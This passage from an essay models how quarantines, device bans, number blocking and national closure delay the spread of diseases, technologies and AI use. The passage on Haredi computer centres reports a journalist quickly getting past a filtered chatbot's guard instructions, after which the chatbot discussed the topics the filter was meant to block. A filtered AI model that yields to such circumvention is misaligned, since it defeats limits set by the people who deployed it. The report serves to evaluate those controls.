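If attempts double every year, a tenfold cut adds about 3.3 years of delay and a hundredfold cut adds about 6.6. The second tenfold cut will probably require more resources than the first, but it adds the same amount of time. If attempts double every four months, a tenfold cut adds only about 13 months. If attempts are already frequent when the barrier goes up, the delay will be shorter than the formula gives.

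Attempts are much easier to resist when their number stays constant than when it grows. On the island, where there are always 10,000 crossings a year, cutting the chance of a leak per crossing from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 lengthens the average wait for the first leak from one year to ten. The designers therefore need to know whether and how fast attempts are growing at least as much as they need to know the current leak rate.

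Simulations of influenza follow the delay formula closely. In *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1*, Bajardi, Poletto and colleagues (2011) fitted a global model to the dates on which the pandemic virus reached each country as it spread from Mexico. Air traffic to and from Mexico fell by about 40 per cent during the outbreak. Their estimates of how fast the virus spread imply that cases doubled roughly every 3.8 days. At that rate, the formula gives a delay of 2.8 days for a 40 per cent cut in travel, and the simulations gave less than 3 days. For a 90 per cent cut, the formula gives 12.6 days, compared with about two weeks in the simulations. They note that two weeks would help hospitals prepare but would not be long enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

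*The Waiting Time for Inter-Country Spread of Pandemic Influenza* shows the same diminishing returns. For a strain whose carriers infect 1.5 others on average, cutting travellers from 400 a day to 100 raises the median delay from 57 to 66 days, and cutting them to 10 raises it only to 83.

The results for COVID-19 are harder to interpret. Liebig, Najeebullah and colleagues (2021), in *Should international borders re-open?*, estimated that Australia's travel bans cut imported cases by about 88 per cent between January and June 2020. That makes *F* about 8, or three doublings. *Assessing the Impact of Reduced Travel on Exportation Dynamics of Novel Coronavirus* put the early doubling time at about five days, so the formula gives a delay of about 15 days. Yet *Effectiveness of International Travel Controls for Delaying Local Outbreaks of COVID-19* (2022) found that early travel controls delayed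 the first peak by an average of five weeks across 165 countries. Part of the difference may come from domestic measures, which slow the doubling and postpone the peak.

### Quarantine in 1918

American Samoa kept influenza out for much longer than the formula would suggest. From 23 November 1918, it made everyone aboard arriving ships wait five days under observation before coming ashore. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) reports that the virus did not arrive until 1920 and caused no recorded deaths in a population of about 8,000. Neighbouring Western Samoa, which had no such quarantine, lost 19 to 22 per cent of its people. The same death rate in American Samoa would have killed between 1,500 and 1,800 people.

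If cases had doubled every four days, even a hundredfold cut would have delayed influenza by less than a month. American Samoa's delay lasted more than a year, probably because an influenza wave ends. As people recover or die, fewer ships carry the virus. The delay formula holds only while attempts are growing, so a barrier that outlasts the growth can cause a far longer delay.

This comparison may make quarantine look better than it was. McLeod and colleagues found usable information on only 11 of 25 South Pacific jurisdictions, four of which had strict quarantine. All four delayed the disease, New Caledonia until July 1921. Fiji and Tahiti released passengers who had no symptoms, and the virus got in. *Back to the Future*, a review of the 1918 pandemic, reports that most maritime quarantines elsewhere failed because they began too late or missed people who did not yet feel ill. Food shortages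 and a lack of medical help also made the epidemic worse in Western Samoa. McLeod and colleagues could not explain why places infected later had fewer deaths, though the virus may have weakened.

Tuvalu, another Pacific nation, benefited more clearly from waiting. Arino and colleagues note that it reported no COVID-19 cases, even in border quarantine, until 20 May 2022. By then it had vaccinated its population.

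### Counted leaks in Australia and New Zealand

Nobody knows how many infected ships American Samoa turned away, so its leak rate is unknown. The data on COVID-19 quarantine are much better. For *Failures of quarantine systems for preventing COVID‐19 outbreaks* (2021), Grout, Katar and colleagues searched government websites for failures up to 15 June 2021. They counted a failure whenever a border or health worker caught the virus, or someone in the community caught it through a link to quarantine. They found 32 failures among 644,982 travellers, or about one per 20,000 travellers.

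An island with that quarantine and 10,000 arrivals a year would have about a 39 per cent chance of at least one failure each year. But the risk depends on how many travellers are infected. About 0.8 per cent of the travellers had the virus, and the quarantine failed once for every 163 infected travellers. If the infected share doubled and the quarantine worked just as well, the risk would rise to 63 per cent.

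A quarantine site can avoid failures by luck. Grout and colleagues describe Howard Springs, a former workers' camp near Darwin, as a success because it had no failures. The whole Northern Territory, which includes the camp, quarantined 16,378 travellers. At the average failure rate for the two countries, a place with that many travellers would have a 44 per cent chance of having no failures. The camp may well have been safer than a city hotel, since it kept people further apart, but its lack of failures alone is weak evidence of that.

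The harm varied enormously between failures. One led to the second wave in the state of Victoria and more than 800 deaths. In New Zealand, 102 days without recorded community transmission ended in August 2020 with a cluster that grew to 179 cases and 3 deaths. *Real-Time Genomics for Tracking Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 Border Incursions* found that the viral genomes were all closely related, which suggests a single leak caused the cluster. Two months earlier, officials had let two arrivals leave quarantine early for a funeral. Both had the virus but infected nobody else.

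Even here, the counts are uncertain. *Opening up safely* examined 30 Australian outbreaks and clusters, and its genetic evidence links ten of them to two travellers, so the number of outbreaks overstates the number of leaks. But Australia did not require tests after people left quarantine, and *COVID-19 in low-tolerance border quarantine systems* notes that without such tests, officials could miss an infected traveller who never developed symptoms or infected anyone.

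The formula matches a simulation of flights from Australia to New Zealand. *Estimating the impact of control measures to prevent outbreaks of COVID-19* estimates that, with a pre-flight test and 14 days of quarantine, an outbreak would occur after 2,594 flights on average. With one flight a day, the formula gives a 13 per cent chance of an outbreak each year and a median wait of 4.9 years, the same median as in the simulation. This match confirms the arithmetic but cannot show that real failures are independent.

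### Where knowledge differs from a virus

People look for things that a government or company has forbidden them. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran, and China has its own restrictions. Early users needed a phone number and an internet address in a permitted country. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) tested whether these restrictions kept scientists from using ChatGPT. They had it polish thousands of older abstracts, trained a classifier to recognise the results, and ran the classifier on preprints (papers posted before peer review). By August 2023, the classifier detected ChatGPT in about 22 per cent of preprints from China and 11 per cent of those from countries where access was legal.

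Chinese scientists may have wanted help with English more than others did. To check this, Bao and colleagues compared Asian countries where English is not an official language. Over the whole study period, use was still about 2 percentage points higher where ChatGPT was unavailable. In the first ten weeks after its release, they found no significant difference. If demand was similar, *F* was about 1 and the restrictions did not delay use.

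The study infers use from wording, such as a fondness for "delve", and it looks only at abstracts. Scientists with legal access may have used ChatGPT more for other tasks, which the study would miss. Scientists may also be better than most people at getting round restrictions, so the result might not apply to a farming village. Even so, the workarounds give reason to doubt the independence assumption. Sellers soon offered approved accounts, phone numbers and connections through other countries. One seller can serve thousands of customers, whereas a traveller who slips past a quarantine officer does not make it easier for the next traveller to do so.

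Australia and New Zealand were able to eliminate COVID-19 more than once because infected people recover and the chain of infection can end. Knowledge does not disappear in this way. Even if interest in a technology fades, old copies still work, so the islanders cannot count on the danger passing as the influenza wave did in 1918.

People behind a barrier can discover a method independently, which has no equivalent in disease quarantine. If a barrier would otherwise delay a method's arrival by 6.6 years but someone on the island would work it out in four, the delay is at most four years. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones similarly limits how long an ability can be kept to a few companies.

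Leaks of knowledge are harder to count, too. Health officials could test for the virus and trace its origin from its genome, but no test shows whether a returning student has learned something forbidden. Most estimates of *p* for knowledge will therefore be guesses, so the designers should try a range of values and see whether the policy still makes sense at the pessimistic end.

The comparison with disease overstates the risk in one respect, because a virus needs no skill from its host, while a weapon design may be useless without equipment, materials and expertise. If only one leak in five reaches somebody who can use it, the island's yearly risk of a leak that matters falls from 63 per cent to 18 per cent.

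## Controlling devices and services in a small community

The Amish and the Haredim have restricted technology by choice for generations, and both now have to decide what to do about AI. Because neither has police who can take away a member's phone, they rely on approved devices, phone companies willing to block numbers, and the opinion of neighbours and religious leaders. Most of the harms they fear come from members' own use and grow with exposure, so a control that members sometimes get around can still be worth having.

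### How an Amish church decides

Each of the roughly 2,600 Amish churches in the United States makes its own decisions about devices and software, as Erik German explains in *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), an article for New York Magazine. German visited the Wengerd family in Holmes County, Ohio, whose church forbids smartphones and social media but allows flip phones, electric bicycles, solar power and internet access through a religious filtering service. Daniel Wengerd, a minister who also runs a business, helped make these decisions.

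The Amish judge a technology mainly by what adopting it would do to their community, and care little about what it is or how it works, according to the media scholar Lindsay Ems in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*. This explains a list that can otherwise look arbitrary. Ems began studying Amish settlements in Indiana in 2012, spent three years there and interviewed about 30 leading members. Jameson Wetmore, who has also studied the Amish, gives two examples in Times Gazette's *Do you know your neighbors?* Television brings another society into the living room. A car lets a family that runs out of eggs drive to the shop, so the family no longer depends on a neighbour who keeps hens.

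Because the churches worry about a machine's effects, they often allow it but limit what it can do. Some permit tractors only with steel wheels, so that nobody can use one as a car (Kelly, 2010). Others let a diesel engine drive a threshing machine as long as horses pull both across the field.

The "black-box phone" applies the same idea to communication. Every day, about 100 building crews left one of the settlements Ems studied and needed to make calls from the road. Several ministers wanted members to give up their mobile phones, because private texting might help people conduct affairs and smartphones gave access to pornography. The compromise was a landline telephone attached to a box that connects it to the mobile network and draws power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It is awkward to carry and cannot send texts or go online. The whole crew shares it and can hear what anyone says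 on it. Amish businesses can also buy a "plain computer" that handles documents and spreadsheets but has no modem, sound or games. One furniture maker exchanges emails with customers through a fax machine.

Each of these devices took time to invent and debate, but AI products change much faster. In Front Porch Republic's *Magnifica Humanitas, Artificial Intelligence, and Amish Country*, the historian Dixie Dillon Lane suggests that a community could settle its general view of AI in an area such as schools and then discuss exceptions, instead of judging every new product from scratch. The Amish did this with cars. They decided long ago against owning and driving them in general, which left them free to consider when they might ride in one.

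The written rules don't fully determine what people do. Ems repeatedly met members who owned a mobile phone although their church forbade it. One of them, a minister named Noah, had a smartphone and a Facebook account, and told her that how you use a technology matters more than whether you use it. In Ems's account, leaders teach members the proper use of a tool, members work out exceptions with their families and churches, and restraint becomes part of being Amish, so she doesn't regard the phones as hypocrisy. She may be right, but she relied largely on leaders, who have some reason to describe rule-breaking kindly. The ministers who wanted the phones gone would probably have seen them as a failure of the ban.

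### Chatbots in Holmes County

Lewis Wengerd, the 21-year-old who called a chatbot about an excavator, belongs to a church that bans smartphones but allows flip phones. He dialled 1-800-CHATGPT from a flip phone sold as a "rugged dumb phone", so he did not break the ban. The ban had depended on simple phones being able to reach only other people.

The ban still works in part, because a voice on a flip phone cannot show pictures or an endless stream of posts. But the voice can give advice, and a caller can come to depend on it, so the ban offers little protection against either.

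Most of the AI use that German found was more ordinary. Amish men in Holmes County use it to write emails, draft contracts and make spreadsheets, mainly for family firms, according to Futurism's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*. Ian Wengerd, who employs about 30 people in metal fabrication, said he would have to close his business if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. None of the people German interviewed uses a smartphone, and nearly all their internet access is filtered and at work. John Wengerd, a 19-year-old who sells chickens, sees it as an advantage that he can't lie in bed asking a chatbot questions. When he goes home, he rides a horse or feeds the chickens.

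The boundary between home and workplace may have more effect than the ban on any particular device. Allowing devices at work lets a firm compete, which addresses the worry that people who refuse AI will lose income, and keeping them out of the home limits the hours in which anyone can form a habit. But this depends on people keeping work technology at work, and they can call the telephone number from anywhere.

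Very few Amish people seem to have tried generative AI. Marcus Yoder, of the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center, estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have internet access and that under 10 per cent of those have tried it. In a settlement of about 40,000, that would be fewer than 2,000 people, as Amish America calculates. This is one local expert's judgement, and Amish America isn't sure whether it includes young people, some of whom can get smartphones more easily than their parents. It also covers only people with internet access, so it would leave out anyone whose only connection is reaching a chatbot by flip phone. German wrote about a family of early adopters, so his account shows what is possible in an Amish church but can't tell us how typical it is.

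### The kosher phone

Phone companies in Israel help Haredi leaders control phone use, a form of control that no Amish church has. The Times of Israel reports that the rabbis had come to accept filtered internet on home computers but tried to keep smartphones out, which led to the kosher phone.

A kosher phone restricts its owner and shows other people that the owner has accepted the restriction. The rabbinical committee and the phone companies gave these phones numbers with a separate code, so anyone who receives a call can tell whether it comes from an unsupervised device, according to the Daily Herald. Ashuri, Shacham and Vidmann write in *Do mobile phone numbers have politics?* that leaders use the numbers to identify members who have unapproved phones and to put social and economic pressure on them. For example, a school that asks parents for a phone number would learn whether they gave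 the number of a kosher phone. A family could still hide a smartphone, but giving out its number would reveal it.

In 2022 Israel had an estimated 500,000 kosher phones, according to Firstpost, which took the figure from The Guardian. The committee that decides which numbers they can call therefore has considerable power, and it has blocked more than pornography. The Israeli Reform Movement and several gay rights organisations petitioned the High Court, objecting that the committee was blocking calls to helplines for gay and transgender people, The Jerusalem Post reported. In July 2021 the communications minister, Yoaz Hendel, barred the committee from blocking welfare services and state institutions. His rules also required phone companies to record the reason for each block and publish a list of blocked numbers, according to The Jerusalem Post. Hendel said that Haredi customers had suffered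 most, because they paid more, received less and had numbers blocked arbitrarily.

Another part of the reform would have let people keep their number when they switched to an ordinary phone, which would have hidden the switch from everyone else. It provoked widespread protest. *Haredi Society and the Internet* (Black, 2022), published by an Israeli security institute, reports that Haredi leaders called the measure a worse threat than the Holocaust. The reform would not have taken away anyone's kosher phone, so that reaction makes more sense if the number mattered as much as the device. The High Court suspended the reform. JPPI's *High Court Snuffs Out Hope for Tech-Savvy Haredim* argues that the court denied hundreds of thousands of people a choice of phone service that other Israelis have.

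Once the committee knows a telephone chatbot's number, it can quickly block that number on every kosher line without asking subscribers to do anything. But somebody has to find each new number. Also, if a bank or clinic starts answering its calls with AI, the committee cannot block the AI without cutting people off from the bank or clinic.

### What the rabbis did about AI

Some Haredi leaders recognised early that people could reach AI by telephone. JTA reported that in 2023 more than a dozen rabbis of Skver, a Hasidic group based in the village of New Square, New York, banned AI "in any shape and form, even by phone". (Hasidim are Haredim who belong to communities led by a hereditary rabbi, or rebbe.) Their letter mentioned phones with text messaging and "even simple phones", according to VINnews. A rabbi's secretary told Shtetl that the matter concerned only New Square. But most Hasidic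 communities in and around New York banned AI outright that spring, according to Gold's *Prominent Admorim and Rabbonim Join Call to Ban AI Technology*.

Even so, the rabbis who met in Lakewood, New Jersey, on 4 January 2026 were alarmed to learn that people without internet access could reach AI by phone. They resolved to hold a day of prayer and fasting, with a half-day fast for people who could not carry out their daily duties during a full one. On that day, schools and yeshivas (colleges of religious study) were to tell students to stop calling and texting AI services. The rabbis also wanted to promote phones and phone lines that block such services, The Yeshiva World reported. They were trying to achieve through persuasion what Israel's committee can achieve by instructing a phone company.

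At a second meeting that week, Rabbi Malkiel Kotler said that Torah learned through AI would not merit the blessing that Jews say over Torah study. The Yeshiva World reported in *Second Lakewood Asifa Addresses Growing Concerns Over AI With Local Roshei Yeshiva* that the organisers had still not set a date for the fast. Keene, who interviewed six rabbis and community leaders in Lakewood for the Forward, wrote that it was unclear whether the fast would happen.

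Keene's interviews show why a better filter would not have resolved religious objections to chatbots. One rabbi feared that people used to a chatbot telling them what they want to hear will no longer cope with friction at home. Others objected that AI removes the toil from religious study. A Haredi leader told Keene that he wanted people to open the book themselves and come up with a question and an answer, because the process is part of what makes study holy. A chatbot could do both kinds of harm without mentioning sex or heresy, so a filter that blocks forbidden subjects would not prevent them.

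In February the rabbis of Gur, a Hasidic group with communities across Israel and in London and the United States, banned any "dialogue" with AI by phone, computer or other means, even for work. They called such dialogue more dangerous than the completely open internet. The ban extends to automated customer service that uses AI. It allows some tools that only produce outputs, such as images, if open-ended conversation is impossible and Gur's own supervisory centre approves, Israel National News reports. The rabbis explained that many people had found "a new, available and convenient friend" and become addicted.

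The Satmar rebbe went further in May, in an address broadcast live to Satmar institutions around the world. He told his followers to keep away from any device that gives access to AI, including approved kosher phones. He said families could keep computers, videos and smartphones out of the home, but "this time there is no such solution". He therefore ordered anyone who knew of another person with a connection to AI to report it immediately to the institution's administration. Israel National News quotes him as saying that anyone who kept quiet would bear the sin.

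While these leaders were restricting AI, other Orthodox groups were building their own. Chabad, a Hasidic movement that welcomes technology, approached the computer scientist Moshe Koppel in 2025, and he then built Rav Dicta, a chatbot that answers from rabbinic literature. Koppel says it is meant for learning and should not replace a living rabbi, according to *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (2026), NEWSru.co.il's Russian summary of a Times of Israel report.

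In September 2026 Guard Your Eyes, an Orthodox group that helps people with internet addiction, launched an AI hotline that works from any phone. Callers ask which filter to use or when a child should have a phone, and the AI answers from nearly 200 vetted resources, according to *Ask It Anything*, a paid advertisement in The Yeshiva World. The advertisement quotes Rabbi Simcha Bunim Cohen of Lakewood, who called AI a tool of the evil inclination and praised the project for "teaching us how to use it". The hotline may give safer answers than a general chatbot, but an advertisement cannot show how well it keeps to its sources. Callers are also still conversing with a machine, which Gur forbids.

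### Choosing what to ban

These communities have drawn their lines in different places, and each line leaves a different gap.

| What leaders ban or limit | What this stops | What it misses | How leaders enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A device: many Amish churches forbid smartphones | Apps, browsing and social media in a pocket | Chatbots that answer an ordinary call; phones that members hide | Neighbours notice the device and ministers talk to the owner |
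| Connections: Israel's rabbinical committee blocks numbers | Calls from kosher lines to any listed number | New numbers; AI on a line that people need; calls from other phones | Phone companies block the calls |
| Content: a filter restricts what a chatbot may discuss | Casual questions on forbidden subjects | Users who argue with the chatbot; dependence on permitted conversations | Software, until the user removes it |
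| A function: Gur forbids dialogue with AI | Companionship and advice from a chatbot on any device | Private conversations; AI voices that callers take for people | A supervisory centre approves tools, and members police themselves |
| All use: Skver forbids AI in every form | Every harm from members' own use, if they obey | Whatever nobody sees | Rabbinic authority |

A ban on a device is easy to understand and check, since a smartphone looks different from a flip phone. It fails when a service moves to a device the community already approved. Blocking connections doesn't depend on anyone's willpower, but it needs a phone company's cooperation, and someone must constantly watch for new numbers. It also gives whoever controls the blocking a power that can cut members off from help.

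Filtering content seems the most reasonable compromise, because it would let people work with AI and still keep out what the rabbis object to. Spiriton tested this for the Israeli news site Shomrim at a computer centre in Bnei Brak that serves Haredim who have no computer at home. The centre used the strictest level of filtering, and the company that runs the filter says it inserts instructions into the AI to keep conversations within bounds. The restrictions held at first, but the Shomrim tester got past them within minutes. The AI then discussed the harms of conversion therapy with the tester, who was posing as a yeshiva student attracted to men, described theologies that deny a supreme being, and encouraged the supposed student to join the army.

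This was one test of one system, by a journalist who was trying to defeat it. Someone who only wants help with an invoice might never come across forbidden material. But the rabbis worry most about people with questions they dare not ask at home, and those people have a strong reason to keep trying.

A stricter filter can let more forbidden conversations through if it drives users to remove it. David, a 32-year-old Haredi man, told Spiriton that several of his friends had removed their stricter filters because these made AI useless for work. Suppose a strict filter stops 90 per cent of forbidden conversations, but 30 per cent of users remove it. If those users ask as many forbidden questions as everyone else, 37 per cent of the conversations get through. If a milder filter stops only 70 per cent but only 5 per cent of users remove it, about 34 per cent get through. These numbers are invented,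 but they show why a designer needs to know how many people remove a control as well as how well it works for those who keep it.

Gur's rule matches the harm most closely. It applies to any device, including those not yet invented, so the rabbis do not have to keep rewriting it. But it can be hard to tell where dialogue begins. A tool that draws a picture from a typed description has produced an output, but if the user asks for a change and the tool replies with a question, they have arguably started a conversation. Gur's supervisory centre decides such cases, so it has to examine each tool and check it again when an update adds a chat window. A member who phones a company may also be unable to tell whether they are speaking to a person.

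The duty to report that the Satmar rebbe imposed is meant to catch AI use that devices and filters miss, but it can work only when somebody else knows about the use. A private call to a chatbot looks like any other call, so informers will mostly discover careless users and people who confide in a friend or relative. Someone worried about their own use might then hide it instead of asking for help, and a teenager with doubts would have to be wary of classmates. The Amish black-box phone also relies on other people, but it is milder because the crew hears the conversation as it happens and nobody has to inform on anyone afterwards.

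### Disagreement inside the communities

Many Haredim object to these measures, for different reasons. *The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026) notes that the Lakewood meeting could not bind Haredim elsewhere, because traditional Orthodox Judaism has no central governing body. It also reports that other Haredi groups mocked the attempted ban and argued that AI has legitimate uses. Readers of The Yeshiva World asked whether the yeshivas would refuse donations from businesses that use AI. One suggested banning it at home and on phones but not in offices, which is roughly what the Wengerds now do. Another wanted training for parents instead of a fast, and several complained that the rabbis did not understand the technology. Others defended the rabbis and were angry at the disrespect. These anonymous comments show that people disagree, but not how many are on each side.

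Even the strongest opponents of AI have to accept some use of it. Rabbi Binyamin Chuta told Spiriton that AI does far more damage to Haredi society than to other people, because it brings outside views into a community run according to the Torah. He fears that a chatbot will list every opinion on a point of religious law and let people pick the easiest one, which he would never do. Yet he said that his daughters, who work in graphic design and accounting, regularly use AI tools. At a meeting in David's community, one of the most opposed to technology, a leading rabbi said that they could no longer discuss banning the internet, only how much of it to allow.

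Among the Amish, the argument is quieter and is about whether a tool serves the community. Daniel Wengerd insisted to German that his church still respected its traditions and was "not just opening the door to anything". Although his family uses AI mainly for business, he had also used ChatGPT to write his wife a Valentine's note. She was touched but could tell it didn't sound like him.

### How well members comply

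Keene told Byron that rabbis have to "create rules that people will follow" and that a rule's strictness is irrelevant when no one observes it. But a rule that only half the members follow may still protect that half, at least as long as they don't conclude that everyone else has given up.

Hardly anyone has measured which of these situations the Haredim are in. According to NEWSru.co.il, an informal 2025 survey by Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University found that 94 per cent of ultra-Orthodox respondents in the United States used AI at least weekly, and that two thirds asked it about religious law. If this were typical, the bans of 2023 would have failed almost completely. But an informal survey may easily miss the people who avoid technology most, and some respondents may belong to groups, such as Chabad, that never banned AI. The survey also came before the Lakewood, Gur and Satmar measures,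 so it cannot measure their effect.

People who enforce the rules aren't confident either. Nechemia Gottlieb, who founded the Technology Awareness Group to filter devices for Orthodox Jews, admits that the group cannot yet control AI effectively. Baruch Kahana, who has spent ten years making phones kosher for the group in Brooklyn, said that one customer's request to remove the AI assistant from WhatsApp was the first he had received. That could mean that few people object to the assistant, or that few know it is there. Yoder's estimate for Holmes County is also hard to interpret, because a church that allows filtered internet may not forbid AI, in which case members who use it aren't breaking a rule.

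The phone companies in Israel could provide better evidence at little cost by counting attempted calls from kosher lines to chatbot numbers before and after the committee blocks those numbers. A fall in attempts would suggest that people had given up on the numbers, although some might have bought a second phone.

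## Closing a country's borders or networks

Unlike a church or rabbinical committee, a state can search every ship, jail people who break its rules, and order all network operators to block the same site. Its restrictions also burden everyone, including people who see no danger in what it keeps out. Governments have closed their countries to foreign trade, news and films, and Italy's government has kept out a chatbot. How much got through depended partly on how hard governments tried to stop it and partly on how much people wanted it.

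### Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns

The Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers of Japan from 1603 to 1868, closed the country in 1639 because they feared Japanese Christians and their Portuguese supporters. *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade* (Bernhofen and Brown, 2005) describes the rules. No Japanese could travel beyond the home islands, and the only foreigners allowed to trade there were the Dutch and the Chinese. The Dutch could send one ship a year to Deshima, a tiny island in Nagasaki harbour, where they could sell only to merchants acting for the shogun's treasury. The Chinese sent 10 to 15 ships a year in the eighteenth century but only three or four by the 1820s.

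Japan traded very little while its borders were closed. By the mid-1840s it exported about 1.2 cents' worth of goods per person each year, compared with 17 cents in 1860, the first full year of open trade.

Ideas entered Japan more easily. The shoguns banned Christian books, along with many scientific works by missionaries, but in 1720 the shogun Yoshimune relaxed the ban for books that did not teach Christianity. Some scholars learned Dutch and studied European medicine and astronomy, a field known as *rangaku*, or "Dutch learning". In 1771 the physician Sugita Genpaku took a Dutch anatomy book to a dissection and saw that its drawings matched the body better than the Chinese texts he knew. He and his colleagues published a translation three years later.

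The shoguns had therefore found a way to admit some useful knowledge without admitting missionaries. But according to Bernhofen and Brown, very little of what the Japanese learned about Western technology reached their economy. In the 1850s, Japanese workers still spun cotton by hand, and ironworkers used small-batch methods like those of fifteenth-century Europe. A scholar could read about a spinning machine, but he could hardly buy one or hire someone who had built one.

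The treasury and the Dutch both profited from the restrictions on trade, so both had a reason to keep them, whatever they thought of Christianity. The treasury resold Dutch goods to Japanese merchants for a little over twice what it had paid. Around 1830, the Dutch sold woollen cloth in Japan for between two and a half and almost five times the price of similar cloth in the Chinese port of Canton.

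The policy largely achieved its original aim. Christianity survived only in secret, mostly in villages around Nagasaki, and the Tokugawa stayed in power for more than two centuries. But closure did not protect Japan from external harm. Japanese weapons technology had stagnated since the early 1600s, and by keeping out foreign technology along with foreign missionaries, the shoguns had left the country less able to refuse foreign demands. When an American naval squadron arrived in 1853 and returned the next year, the government could not drive it away, and Britain's defeat of China in the Opium War had shown how dangerous resistance could be. Japan agreed in 1854 to let American ships call at two ports and in 1858 to open trade, which began on 4 July 1859. The Western powers then held its tariffs to 5 per cent or less.

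### What closure cost Japan

Japan went from almost no trade to almost free trade within seven years, and it imported hardly any modern machinery for the first 15 years. Trade policy was therefore the main thing that changed in the economy, so Bernhofen and Brown could estimate what isolation had cost. They asked how much Japanese incomes would have had to rise in 1851–53, the last years of isolation, for people to afford what they could have consumed with trade.

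An example with two goods and invented prices illustrates their method. Suppose that in closed Japan a bundle of silk costs 10 coins and a musket costs 30, while abroad one bundle of silk buys one musket. Japan can then trade something worth 10 coins at home for something worth 30, so it gains at most 20. It may gain less, because farmers have to use worse land or give up other crops to produce extra silk. If the extra bundle costs 14 coins to produce, the gain is only 16.

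For the whole economy, let *p* be the list of prices in closed Japan and *T* the list of net imports (imports minus exports) that Japan would have had with open trade. Multiply each good's price by its net imports and add up the results:

gain from trade ≤ *p* · *T*

This is an upper bound because the right-hand side leaves out the rising cost of producing more exports. Its great advantage is that it can be calculated from prices and trade records alone, without knowing what Japanese consumers preferred or how Japanese farms worked.

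Bernhofen and Brown collected prices from the closed period for most traded goods. For *T* they used customs records from 1868 to 1875, scaled down because the economy had grown since the early 1850s. The gain came to about 0.22 gold ryō (the Japanese currency) per person per year. Nobody recorded national income at the time, so they estimated it by working forward from a regional estimate for 1840 and backward from national estimates for around 1880. The result was between 2.4 and about 4 ryō per person, which makes the gain 5.4 to 9.1 per cent of income. They conclude that closure cost Japan at most 8 or 9 per cent of its national income.

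Roughly two thirds of the estimated gain came from woollen cloth and muskets. Japan had no sheep, and its own guns were far behind Western ones, so both goods were rare and expensive. The figures for their prices in closed Japan come from scattered reports of what a few foreign ships had sold, which makes this the weakest part of the estimate.

Bernhofen and Brown's estimate of an 8 or 9 per cent loss seems small for such an extreme policy. An earlier economist, J. Richard Huber, put the gain from opening as high as 65 per cent, but they object that his comparison ran into the late 1870s, when Western technology was arriving, and that he measured city wages instead of national income. Their own estimate covers only what Japan lost each year by making the wrong mix of goods with the methods it had. It leaves out better methods that Japan might have adopted much earlier. If isolation had slowed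 growth by only half a percentage point a year, incomes after 200 years would have been 63 per cent lower than they could have been. Nobody knows how much isolation actually slowed growth, but Bernhofen and Brown expect these slower effects to be much larger than the ones they measured.

A country that closes itself to one technology may lose little by going without it for a year, but it may lose far more by falling behind everyone who keeps improving it. It should distinguish between these two losses, and the second will not be visible in the first year.

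### Internet filtering in China

China trades with the whole world but filters what its people can see online. Since 2003 its "Great Firewall" has blocked connections from mainland China to selected foreign websites, which in 2015–17 included Google, YouTube, Facebook and 9 of the world's 20 most popular news sites. Anyone could get round the filter with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through a computer abroad. Some VPNs were free and others cost up to 25 dollars a month, but only about 1 to 8 per cent of Chinese internet users regularly bought such a tool.

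The price of a VPN may have put people off, or few of them may have wanted the content that China's internet filter blocked. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested these explanations with an experiment. In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing, most of them at one of the country's best. They set aside 331 who already used a tool to get round the filter. Of the other 1,476, they randomly chose two thirds to receive a fast, easy VPN free for 18 months.

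They also randomly chose two thirds of the students to receive encouragement for the first four months. These students received newsletters about blocked foreign news sites for two months. Over the next two months they received four quizzes whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the New York Times, and they earned $2.50 for each correct answer. Because the two lotteries were separate, Chen and Yang could compare students who had only free access with students who had both access and encouragement.

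Free access alone had very little effect. Only 53 per cent of these students activated the VPN, despite six reminders, whereas 86 per cent of students who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated it within a week. Active VPN users spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, but they went to Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, and fewer than 5 per cent of them regularly read foreign news.

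Encouragement raised activation by 15 percentage points, to about 68 per cent. The newsletters alone hardly changed what students read, so not knowing the sites existed was not the main obstacle. The quizzes did change their reading. While the quizzes lasted, students read the New York Times for 5.6 minutes a week. Over the remaining 14 months, without payment, they still read it for 4.4 minutes a week more than students who had only free access. Paying subscribers in the United States, by comparison, averaged 12.9 minutes. By the end, about 23 per cent of the newly exposed students were paying for a VPN themselves. Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated how much they would value uncensored news.

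What the students read changed their views. Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary of the published results from a research centre on China's economy, reports that the exposed students were 42 per cent more likely to know about protests such as Hong Kong's in 2014. Their trust in China's government was 21 per cent lower, and they were 64 per cent more likely to plan to leave for graduate study abroad. The filter had been blocking information that mattered to the government and that the students valued once they had it.

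The information did not spread far. When a student read foreign news and learned about a censored event, their roommate became 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. The copying rate *R*, the number of others each informed student informed, was far below one. In Chen and Yang's simple model of the student population, based on these results, giving free VPNs to many more students would leave most of them uninformed, but giving every student both a VPN and encouragement would eventually inform nearly all of them.

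Fear might explain some of the low demand, but the evidence suggests it was not the main reason. The students knew that the VPN logged their browsing, yet 77 per cent of the men and 62 per cent of the women used it to visit a pornographic site at least once. The sample is a stronger reason for caution. The experiment excluded the 18 per cent of students who already had a tool, the group that wanted foreign websites most. It measured demand among the rest, who were still unusually well educated, and about a quarter of the original participants did not complete the final survey. The results are weak evidence of how a farmer or a factory worker would respond.

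### Why mild friction can work better than a sudden ban

The Chinese government could have blocked most VPNs. It disrupted some every March, when parliament meets, but otherwise left them working, presumably because many businesses needed them. Companies and determined individuals could still reach blocked sites, while the trouble and expense deterred nearly everyone else. This arrangement also suited Chinese internet firms. In 2017 all ten of the most visited websites in China were domestic, compared with four of ten in Hong Kong.

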